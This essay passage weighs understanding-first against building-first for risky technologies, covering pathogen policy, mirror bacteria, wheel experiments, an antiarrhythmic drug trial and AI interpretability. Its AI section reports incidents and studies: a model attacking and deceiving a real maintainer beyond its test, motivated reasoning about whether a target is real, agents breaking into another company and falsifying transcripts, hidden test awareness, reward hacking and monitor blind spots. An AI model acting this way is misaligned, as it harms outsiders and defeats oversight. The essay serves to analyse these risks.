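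The policy bars federal funding for work on biological agents if the work could seriously harm society and has, or runs a substantial risk of having, any of seven outcomes. They include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. A project that only might lead to such an outcome can still get funding if an independent review body finds that it falls outside the ban. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

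Unusually, the policy treats knowledge itself as a possible harm. Its definition of serious consequences for society includes an "information hazard", and researchers must consider informational risks as well as biological ones. But it permits purely computational work, even the design of new agents, unless the work involves a country or organisation of concern. It also does not restrict most privately funded research, because a wider ban would need new legislation.

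Microbiologists object that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. The policy says it does not prohibit the development of medical countermeasures, but researchers may not be able to tell in advance whether an experiment is allowed. Even Lipsitch, who wants stricter controls, shares this worry, saying in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive".

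The 2025 suspensions show how broad a restriction can become. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects will stay suspended, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension continues until agencies have issued detailed guidance, which was due by mid-November, and the new reviews are in place.

### Mirror bacteria

With H5N1 the public argument began after the viruses existed. With mirror bacteria it began long before anyone could make one.

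Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Life uses mainly one form of each. Its DNA contains right-handed sugars, and its proteins consist of left-handed amino acids. Chemists can already make some of the mirror versions. The body breaks these down slowly, so they could be used in long-lasting medicines, but large mirror proteins are hard to produce in quantity. Some researchers therefore proposed a bacterium made entirely of mirror molecules, which could produce them.

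Mirror life at first seemed safe as well as useful. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes the enthusiasm of George Church and Ed Regis, whose book *Regenesis* suggested that mirror life would be isolated from ordinary life and unable to affect it. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

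In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that the same separateness could be catastrophic. Their reasoning, which they set out more fully in a long technical report, runs roughly as follows:

1. An immune system detects many invaders by cutting up their proteins, and its enzymes fit proteins of the natural form. It might hardly notice mirror bacteria.
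2. Viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would mostly be unable to infect or digest them.
3. Some nutrients have no left-handed or right-handed form, so mirror bacteria could find food outside a laboratory.
4. Mirror antibiotics and other countermeasures would probably be unable to control them once they had spread through soil, water and living things.

If all four steps are right, a single escape could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and nobody could reverse it. The article recommended against creating mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Its co-authors included Church and Kate Adamala, who had worked towards mirror cells herself, as Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports.

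This is probably the clearest example of understanding first since the calculation about igniting the atmosphere, but the reasoning is less conclusive. Physicists at Los Alamos assumed the worst about fusion in air and still found that the reaction would die out. Biologists have no equation that sets a limit on what a new organism could do. They can show that several natural defences would probably fail, but not how fast mirror bacteria would grow in a forest or a lung. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) quotes an acknowledgement, in the record of a UK government meeting in January 2025, that people won't understand many of the risks unless mirror life comes into being. Supporters of building first could say the same about most technologies, but creating mirror life to learn its risks might itself cause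 the disaster.

There was also time to discuss the risks of mirror life. The Congressional Research Service cites the technical report's view that mirror life is impossible with current technology, and a speaker at a symposium described in *Mirror life at the crossroads* thought it might be 10 to 30 years away. This delay eased a problem Bostrom illustrated with an imaginary Szilard, who could not warn other physicists about an easily made bomb without telling them how to make it. The warning about mirror bacteria tells malicious people that such a weapon might be possible, but none of them could build it at present.

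Imperiale and Casadevall, two founding members of the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers, largely accept the warning. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026), they ask whether a dangerous experiment is needed to protect humanity from a serious threat, whether suitable experts have weighed it carefully, and whether people can minimise its risks. Mirror molecules mostly meet these criteria, but mirror organisms do not, because there may be safer ways to make mirror proteins and because even the strictest laboratory might not be safe enough if one escape could end human life.

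They also give reasons for doubt. Some natural bacteria have coats that contain mirror amino acids, and an experimental vaccine based on one such coat produced antibodies, so the immune system would not be completely helpless. They think it would still lack an important part of its response. They consider whether mirror microbes might already exist undetected, in which case ordinary life may be able to cope with them, but they know of no evidence for this. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* sets out possible benefits and objects that the discussion has dwelt on the dangers. Those benefits would justify a risk of this kind only if they were very large and impossible to get from mirror molecules alone.

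Funders and public bodies responded quickly by the usual standards. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders have ruled out funding the creation of mirror life. In 2025 the Institut Pasteur, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies held meetings on the subject, and Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the warning. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a briefing in March 2026. The US policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so it cannot receive federal funding.

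However, Huxiu's September article says that no government has yet banned the work by law. Some supporters of the warning argue in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint won't stop a determined attacker once the technology is within reach. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start now on laws and treaties, because these take years, and treat countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

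Some defences against mirror bacteria can be developed without making the bacteria. Present methods of detecting biological threats would miss them because they recognise only natural molecules. MacKenzie and colleagues propose using fluorescent dyes that emit light that twists differently depending on the form of the molecule they attach to. Researchers could test the idea safely on a left-handed type of DNA that occurs naturally. If it works, it would help people detect mirror bacteria without helping them much to build any.

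### Knowledge that mainly protects

How much a finding must help defenders depends partly on whether nature poses the same threat. Suppose natural pandemics kill an average of 20,000 people a year, and accidents and attacks with similar viruses kill another 5,000. A new finding doubles the deaths from accidents and attacks to 10,000, but it also leads to a vaccine that prevents some deaths from every source. The yearly total rises from 25,000 to 27,000 if the vaccine prevents a tenth of all deaths, but falls to 24,000 if it prevents a fifth. With no natural threat, the vaccine would have to prevent half of all deaths to offset the doubling.

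This is why the case for some risky flu research is stronger than the case for making mirror bacteria to study them. Flu will keep evolving whatever scientists do, while mirror bacteria, as far as anyone knows, will exist only if somebody makes them. Nerve agents are also artificial, but they already existed when Wilson began studying the enzyme, and related pesticides were putting farm workers at risk. By then a better antidote could save lives, and avoiding the research would not have removed the danger.

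Knowledge mainly aids protection when it helps people detect, contain or treat a harm and adds little to anyone's ability to cause it. Pralidoxime, the tests of weakened *E. coli* and the proposed dyes for mirror bacteria all nearly fit this description. Knowing which changes make a compound more toxic or a virus more transmissible helps both attackers and defenders, and defenders may need years to turn that knowledge into a vaccine or a working surveillance system. Publishing it permanently removes one obstacle for attackers, though they still need skill, materials and a laboratory.

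Researchers can't always predict what kind of knowledge their work will produce. Schrader and the chemists at ICI were all trying to kill insects. A rule that judged research by its purpose would have approved both projects, so reviewers also need to assess the results. The German War Office did examine Schrader's results in 1936, but it was looking for a weapon.

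## Laboratory experiments and medical trials

Experiments can separate the effects of missing knowledge from those of the haste, secrecy and luck that came with it in the historical cases. Researchers have used them to test two questions narrower than whether the order of development affects the danger: whether people can improve a technology without understanding it, and whether a plausible account of how a treatment works makes it safer to use.

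### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In a 2019 paper in Nature Human Behaviour, Maxime Derex, who studies how culture evolves, and three colleagues reported the best-known experiment on the first question. They built a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could be set in 12 positions, which gave 20,736 arrangements. Participants tried to make the wheel descend as fast as possible.

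The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. Placing the weights close to the axle lowers the moment of inertia, so the wheel is easier to spin. The wheel also gets a better start if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side. These two aims conflict, because moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also makes the wheel harder to spin.

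The 140 participants, students in Lille, worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Participants then took a test of understanding, in which they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. In 14 chains people passed on only their arrangements, while in the other 14 they also passed on a short written theory of what made the wheel fast.

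In the chains without theories, the average descent time fell from about 29 seconds on the first person's last try to 25 seconds by the end of the chain. The fastest possible time was about 23 seconds. Scores on the test of understanding stayed flat, at 4.6 out of 10 for the first participants and 4.5 for the fifth. People had reached a good design by keeping changes that worked, but they did not search blindly, since most of their wheels had the centre of mass in a sensible place from the start.

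Passing on theories made little difference to speed or understanding, though the last people in those chains scored slightly better on understanding. Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Of the 56 people who inherited one, 15 learned only about inertia, 17 only about the centre of mass, 6 about both, and 18 received an irrelevant theory.

The incomplete theories narrowed what people tried. Those who had read that the weights should be near the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they never saw what happened when the centre of mass moved. They did better than other participants on questions about inertia and worse on questions about the centre of mass. People who had read only about the centre of mass showed the opposite pattern. With only two properties to learn, the gain and the loss cancelled out. Derex and colleagues expect that in a technology with many variables,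 knowing more about one would not make up for neglecting the rest.

This is limited evidence that developing understanding first can be risky. The theories came from students who had made five attempts, and no group received a correct explanation from someone who knew the physics. The six people who inherited both principles did build the right kind of wheel, compact but lopsided, though six people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

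### Whether understanding really stayed flat

A team in Lyon doubted the test. One member explains in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that each question offered three answers, "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference", and that the third was always wrong. Participants who expected all three to be equally common might have chosen "no difference" a third of the time. This would have lowered scores all along the chain, so it cannot alone explain why scores stayed flat, but it could have hidden a modest rise. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without the third option, and found that understanding improved along with speed.

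*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version, run in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Speed rose again, and the written theories improved over the first four people in a chain. Better theories were correlated with faster wheels, but scores on the picture test were correlated with neither. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test measured skill at comparing wheels, whereas participants had practised building them. Later participants had inherited both better arrangements and better explanations, so the correlation between theories and speed doesn't show which caused the other.

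The three experiments suggest that people can greatly improve a device while understanding it poorly. They also suggest that people often learn something about the device as they improve it, which gives some support to building first.

Evidence from a real technology is less encouraging about learning from use. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study by Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood of the bows made by the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. A bow maker has to trade some mechanical qualities against others. The makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others, and custom seemed to guide some important choices. The researchers found no statistical evidence that older makers knew more. The bows still work well, so people may use a tool successfully all their lives and have large gaps in what they know about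 it.

Such gaps matter more when something changes, as the drying process did at Oppau. None of the wheel experiments tested how people cope with a change, because the track and wheel stayed the same throughout each chain.

### Heart drugs that suppressed the warning sign

In the 1980s cardiologists had a persuasive explanation of why many heart attack survivors died suddenly. A heart attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and the heart then produces extra beats that come too early. An extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the main pumping chambers quiver and stop moving blood. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. But nobody knew whether the treatment reduced the risk of death, as a trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledged.

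The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this theory with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. It recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. According to the trial record in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, patients first took a drug openly so that doctors could see whether it suppressed their extra beats. Only those who responded entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned the drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. This was the most favorable test of the theory, because the drugs had already suppressed extra beats in every patient compared.

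The organisers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, less than two years after enrolment began, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 of the 743 on placebo had died after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
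|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with moricizine alone. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the organisers changed the entry rules to enrol patients at greater risk of serious rhythm problems, who had more to gain. They stopped that part early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

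### How a partial explanation misled doctors

The higher death rate means that the drugs did something besides suppress the extra beats. If those beats had been only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have been useless but harmless. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* identifies the drugs' main action as blocking sodium channels, which heart cells use to pass on the electrical signal. A common explanation is that slowing the signal in damaged muscle can let it travel in a loop, which starts a fatal rhythm.

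Cardiologists had described one way the drugs could improve survival, but a drug can affect survival in several ways. Even if the theory had been right, the drugs could have prevented at most the deaths from abnormal heart rhythms that occurred without them, about 2% of the placebo group. An unexamined side effect that killed slightly more than 2% of treated patients would have been enough to make the treatment harmful overall.

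Doctors would probably not have noticed the extra deaths in ordinary practice. If a doctor had 20 such patients, the drugs would raise the expected number of deaths over ten months from 0.7 to 1.7, and these patients were already known to be at risk of dying. Each patient's heart recording would also show fewer extra beats, which the doctor would take as a sign that the drugs were working.

The trial revealed the drugs' harm without anyone having to explain its cause. Random assignment makes two large groups similar in nearly everything except the treatment, including factors nobody has thought to measure, and a count of deaths includes deaths from every cause. About 37 more patients died on the drugs than the placebo rate would have predicted, but the same excess rate among 100,000 patients would have meant about 4,800 deaths.

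Philosophers of medicine often cite the case as proof that statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes Bennett Holman's objection that drug companies' influence distorted the evidence too badly for the case to support such a general lesson. He may be right about why doctors trusted the drugs, but his objection does not affect the trial's death counts.

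A trial also does not establish what will happen to people unlike its participants. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts the official warning against flecainide for patients who have had a heart attack and whose hearts pump weakly, but argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. Knowledge of mechanism is still useful after a trial, because doctors need some idea of why the drug was dangerous before they can judge which patients resemble those who took part.

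### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

Drug regulators generally require evidence of a drug's effects but not an explanation of them. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug without knowing how it works, and cites the diabetes drug metformin as an example whose action is still unclear. In Zittrain's terms, regulators accept intellectual debt (using something that works before knowing why it works) but require a trial first.

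Drugs with unclear mechanisms make up a smaller share of new approvals than people sometimes suppose. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the new drugs approved from 2013 to 2023. The mechanism was unclear for 49 of the 583 that the FDA approved (8.4%) and for 12 of the 424 approved through the European Medicines Agency (2.8%). They suggest that the FDA accepts more uncertainty, though the two agencies also considered different sets of drugs.

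Estimates of how many approved drugs work in unknown ways depend on how thoroughly researchers have looked. Earlier reviews had found that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target (the molecule in the body that a drug mainly acts on) and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes* (Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues, 2012) examined 78 approved drugs that a leading database listed without a target. Other scientists had already published targets for most of them, and only 13 remained unexplained, about 1% of the approved drugs in the database.

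A recorded explanation can also be wrong. Pharmacologists had long accepted that benzquinamide, a drug for nausea, acted on two families of receptor, but Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues tested it and found no substantial effect on either. Even when a drug's target is known, it is only part of the mechanism. Pharmacologists knew that encainide and flecainide blocked sodium channels, so a survey of this kind would have counted both as understood.

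A researcher could test whether drugs whose workings are unexplained are more dangerous by comparing how often they and other drugs leave the market or acquire serious warnings. In *US postmarketed drug removals*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) examined 166 drugs removed from the American market, including encainide. The classes with the most removals were a family of anti-inflammatory painkillers, with 13, and the fluoroquinolone antibiotics, with 10. Scientists know how both classes work, but both are large and widely used, so harm has more opportunity to appear.

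A companion study, *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026), covers 626 drugs that carry the agency's strongest warning. It found that drugs of the same class often share dangers. Opioids can suppress breathing, for example, and a common class of blood-pressure drugs can harm a fetus. Doctors who know a new drug's mechanism can therefore know which harms to watch for. But neither study was designed to compare drugs whose mechanisms are known with drugs whose mechanisms are not, and no other study that makes this comparison has been found.

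Such a study would have to be large. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of 528 new drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, or 4.2%, later left the market. At that rate, about two of the FDA's 49 drugs with unclear mechanisms would be expected to leave. If an unclear mechanism doubled the risk, the expected number would be four, but two or fewer would still leave about a fifth of the time by chance.

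### When a trial is impossible

None of these studies assigned one group to learn before building and another to build before learning, then compared the harm. The wheel chains come closest, but they measured speed, not harm. A wheel that would not roll used up one of its maker's five tries, and the result came in about half a minute. Under those conditions there is little reason to wait for a theory, and the same was partly true of vaccination.

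The heart trial was dangerous, but the danger was limited because one patient's death did not endanger another and the organisers could stop the treatment. The deaths also came soon enough to notice. If the drugs had taken ten years to cause harm, a trial with an average follow-up of ten months would not have detected it.

The most dangerous technologies may meet none of these conditions. A trial needs many separate outcomes and an untreated group that stays untreated. An engineered virus could spread from one group to the other, and a disaster that affected everybody would leave no group for comparison. Researchers can still test small or weakened versions, as they did with boilers in a quarry and with disabled bacteria after Asilomar. But they need some knowledge of how the technology works to judge whether the full-scale version will behave like the one they tested.

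## AI systems are more capable than they are understood

AI developers test their models extensively before release, but they cannot explain most of what happens inside them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the progress of AI is too strong to stop, but that people can change the order in which they build things. He wanted interpretability, research into what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs, to succeed before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

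Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Amodei starts from how developers make a model. Programmers write the instructions behind everything ordinary software does, whereas a language model's abilities emerge during training. Amodei says such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his colleague Chris Olah. He compares the process to growing a plant on a trellis, where the gardener decides roughly where the plant will go but not the shape of each branch.

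Amodei traces several dangers to this lack of understanding. Developers cannot inspect a model and predict what harm it might do, so they have to test for harmful behaviour, and a deceptive model might pass. They can only find out which tricks make a model reveal dangerous information by trying them. The lack of evidence also makes it hard to agree on how serious the danger is. Amodei says that some people find the theoretical arguments about deceptive AI thoroughly convincing and others find them laughable, and he sympathises with both.

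### Whether such ignorance is new

Earlier technologies count against Amodei's claim that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Doctors vaccinated people for most of a century before germ theory, and pharmacologists still cannot fully explain how metformin works. Farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, so even his comparison of AI to a plant suggests a precedent. In a footnote, he lists economies, snowflakes and brain development among systems that people understand in principle but not in detail.

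AI is more unusual in that developers can read every number in a model and rerun it as often as they like, yet still lack an explanation of how it works. A single model may also write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer, so it could fail in far more untested conditions than a vaccine, which does one thing. Amodei's practical concern is that future systems will have too much autonomy for people to remain ignorant of how they work, and this would be just as serious if earlier technologies had been as poorly understood.

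### The state of interpretability

Early researchers hoped to find out what each neuron in a language model represents, but most neurons respond to many unrelated concepts because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers later found combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts, which they call features. Anthropic identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3% of Sonnet's features.

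Researchers have also traced how some features work together. When somebody asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. In 2025 they had found only a few such circuits, and Amodei expected there to be millions.

Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei was more cautious about a dependable "MRI for AI" that would work even on very advanced models, which he expected between 2030 and 2035. Yet he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his own estimates, AI might therefore reach that level several years before such a tool was ready, though partial progress in interpretability might prove good enough.

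Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, but this has proved difficult. Over the past year it has turned to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" by December 2025, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

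Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that starts as two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives a snapshot of the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, and produces a written description of it.
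2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
3. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry real information about the activity.

Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model had internally registered that it was taking a test but did not mention this in its output. However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions. A description could help the second copy and still contain false statements, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

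Other tools are useful because they detect a problem, even though they don't explain its cause. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked.

Lindsey reports that some of Anthropic's monitors for its working systems now use tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team's change of direction is consistent with the 2027 goal, which was to detect problems, not to explain everything. But the tools still need much improvement, and success will be hard to verify because nobody can count the problems they miss.

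Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This older way of understanding models has become less dependable. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers can therefore understand a new model less well than the one it replaced, even while their tools improve.

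### Comparing capability with understanding

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 this was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models and reports that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks, so it is not perfectly comparable with the 2025 one.

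Researchers have no equivalent unit for understanding. A count of features shows how much of a model they have labelled, but not whether they could predict what it will do in a new situation. A better measure would be how often they correctly predict a model's behaviour in untried conditions after examining its internals. Without such scores over time, the claim that capability is ahead of understanding depends on expert judgement, though Lindsey's account supports it.

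AI may also be reducing the time available. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports a wide range of uncertainty, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders can't properly check the estimate without that evidence.

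### Explaining harmful conduct afterwards

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the model's usual safeguards. Mythos 5 went beyond the simulated network and tried to compromise a real software project, partly by deceiving its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

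The model had described the maintainer as part of the exercise in its written reasoning, which suggested a possible explanation for its behaviour, that it had too little information to tell a real person from a simulated one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. To a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, they added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue, using a simulator so that nothing reached the real internet.

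When asked, the model usually answered, with about four clarifications in the summary, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it went on with the attack in every trial, even with all 16 clarifications. Anyone who had only questioned the model would have expected it to stop. In another 25 trials, the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in three, so missing information cannot have been the whole cause.

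Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated ordinary signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of a staged target. They found no clearly invalid reasons for believing the maintainer was real. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the models' conclusions depended on what would let the task continue. They suspect that training favoured models that reason this way because it helps them complete tasks, but they lacked information about the training and describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

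That explanation is only partial, and it came three months after the incident. The investigators reproduced the behaviour and ruled out a simple cause. German chemists made similar progress after Oppau, when they managed to detonate loosely packed fertiliser but didn't know why the packing mattered. At Hanford, physicists traced the reactor's failure to xenon within days because they could use nuclear theory to calculate xenon's effects. AISI's investigators had no comparable theory of language models. They relied heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, which they had no clear way to verify.

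Other investigators had the same difficulty after a separate incident that July, in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. OpenAI said that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but that monitoring was not running at the time.

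Developers and evaluators can strengthen protections before they can fully explain a model's behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the AISI incident and three similar ones partly to poor operational security. Evaluators can cut off a model's internet access without knowing why it attacks strangers, just as inspectors could find a weak boiler without thermodynamics. Monitoring depends more on understanding the model. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the other incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

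AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the problem was. Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of trials, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Among Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of trials and Opus 5.5 in none. But these later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, a suspicion Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of trials. The investigators could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Tools that read the models' internal activity might help to separate the two, even without a complete account of how the models work.

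### Whether AI speeds up understanding

AI's effect on the gap between capability and understanding depends on which kind of research it speeds up more. If it speeds up both equally, the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. If it speeds up only capability research, the gap grows. Suppose a dangerous capability is two years away and the understanding needed to control it is five years away. Doubling the speed of capability research alone would widen the gap from three years to four.

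AI can help with safety problems that researchers know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). Working in teams of five, the agents proposed training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared their results. Each team had up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced every failure while largely preserving the models' general abilities. These methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had never seen.

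Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea for each of these seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods receive slightly inaccurate scores, the highest score will be too high.

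Another trial was closer to what AI companies might do in practice. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the early version's score on a safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

In both trials the agents produced countermeasures, which can work without anyone knowing why. An agent can try many training methods and keep the one that scores best, much as participants improved Derex's wheel without learning the physics. The agents did write a short paper explaining each method before testing it, so people can study their reasoning. They also sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun an unchanged method hoping for a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures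 may appear only when an AI agent works for days. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback comes sooner.

AI seems to be worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 did not clearly beat chance. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals in four fields, based on the literature up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell well short on concrete approaches.

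Experts can be wrong, and models do better when judged by whether their experiments work than by whether they agree with experts. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. However, when models had to design new tests of AI systems in METR's November evaluation, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

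*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) distinguishes between improving a number and deciding which numbers are worth improving, and these results fit that distinction. People can delegate the first kind of work to AI but still have to do much of the second themselves. Capability research probably involves more of the first kind than safety research does, so automation may favour it unless researchers find better ways to measure safety.

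### Proposals to slow the pace

Amodei's 2025 essay proposed gaining time for interpretability by restricting chip exports to China. He thought this could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to understand their models before building truly powerful AI. On METR's trend, the length of the tasks that models can complete grows about tenfold a year, so a delay of even one year would hold back a great deal of capability.

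The incidents of July 2026 led to more discussion of deliberately pacing the development of the most advanced models, as Anthropic noted that August.

The AI Futures Project had published its own pacing proposals in *AI 2040* (July 2026). Its forecasters assessed a cap on each company's risk, which Gan modelled as a 12-month pause. The cap would bind several companies at once, so it could do more than a voluntary delay by one of them.

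But somebody has to measure risk in order to cap it. AISI could not tell whether Anthropic's newer models were safer or merely better at recognising tests, so an assessor might approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one. Assessors could allow a wide margin for error, as DuPont did when it built spare capacity into the Hanford reactor, though companies would probably dispute how wide it should be. Assessors would also need confidential evidence, and the public would have to trust conclusions it could not fully check.

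Competition is another obstacle to delay. Amodei himself wrote in 2025 that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, any slowdown would be "essentially impossible". A company that waits alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. People who favour building first would object that delay also postpones a model's benefits and what researchers would learn from it. Bostrom warns that a badly timed pause could discourage a more useful one later.

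### The missing comparison

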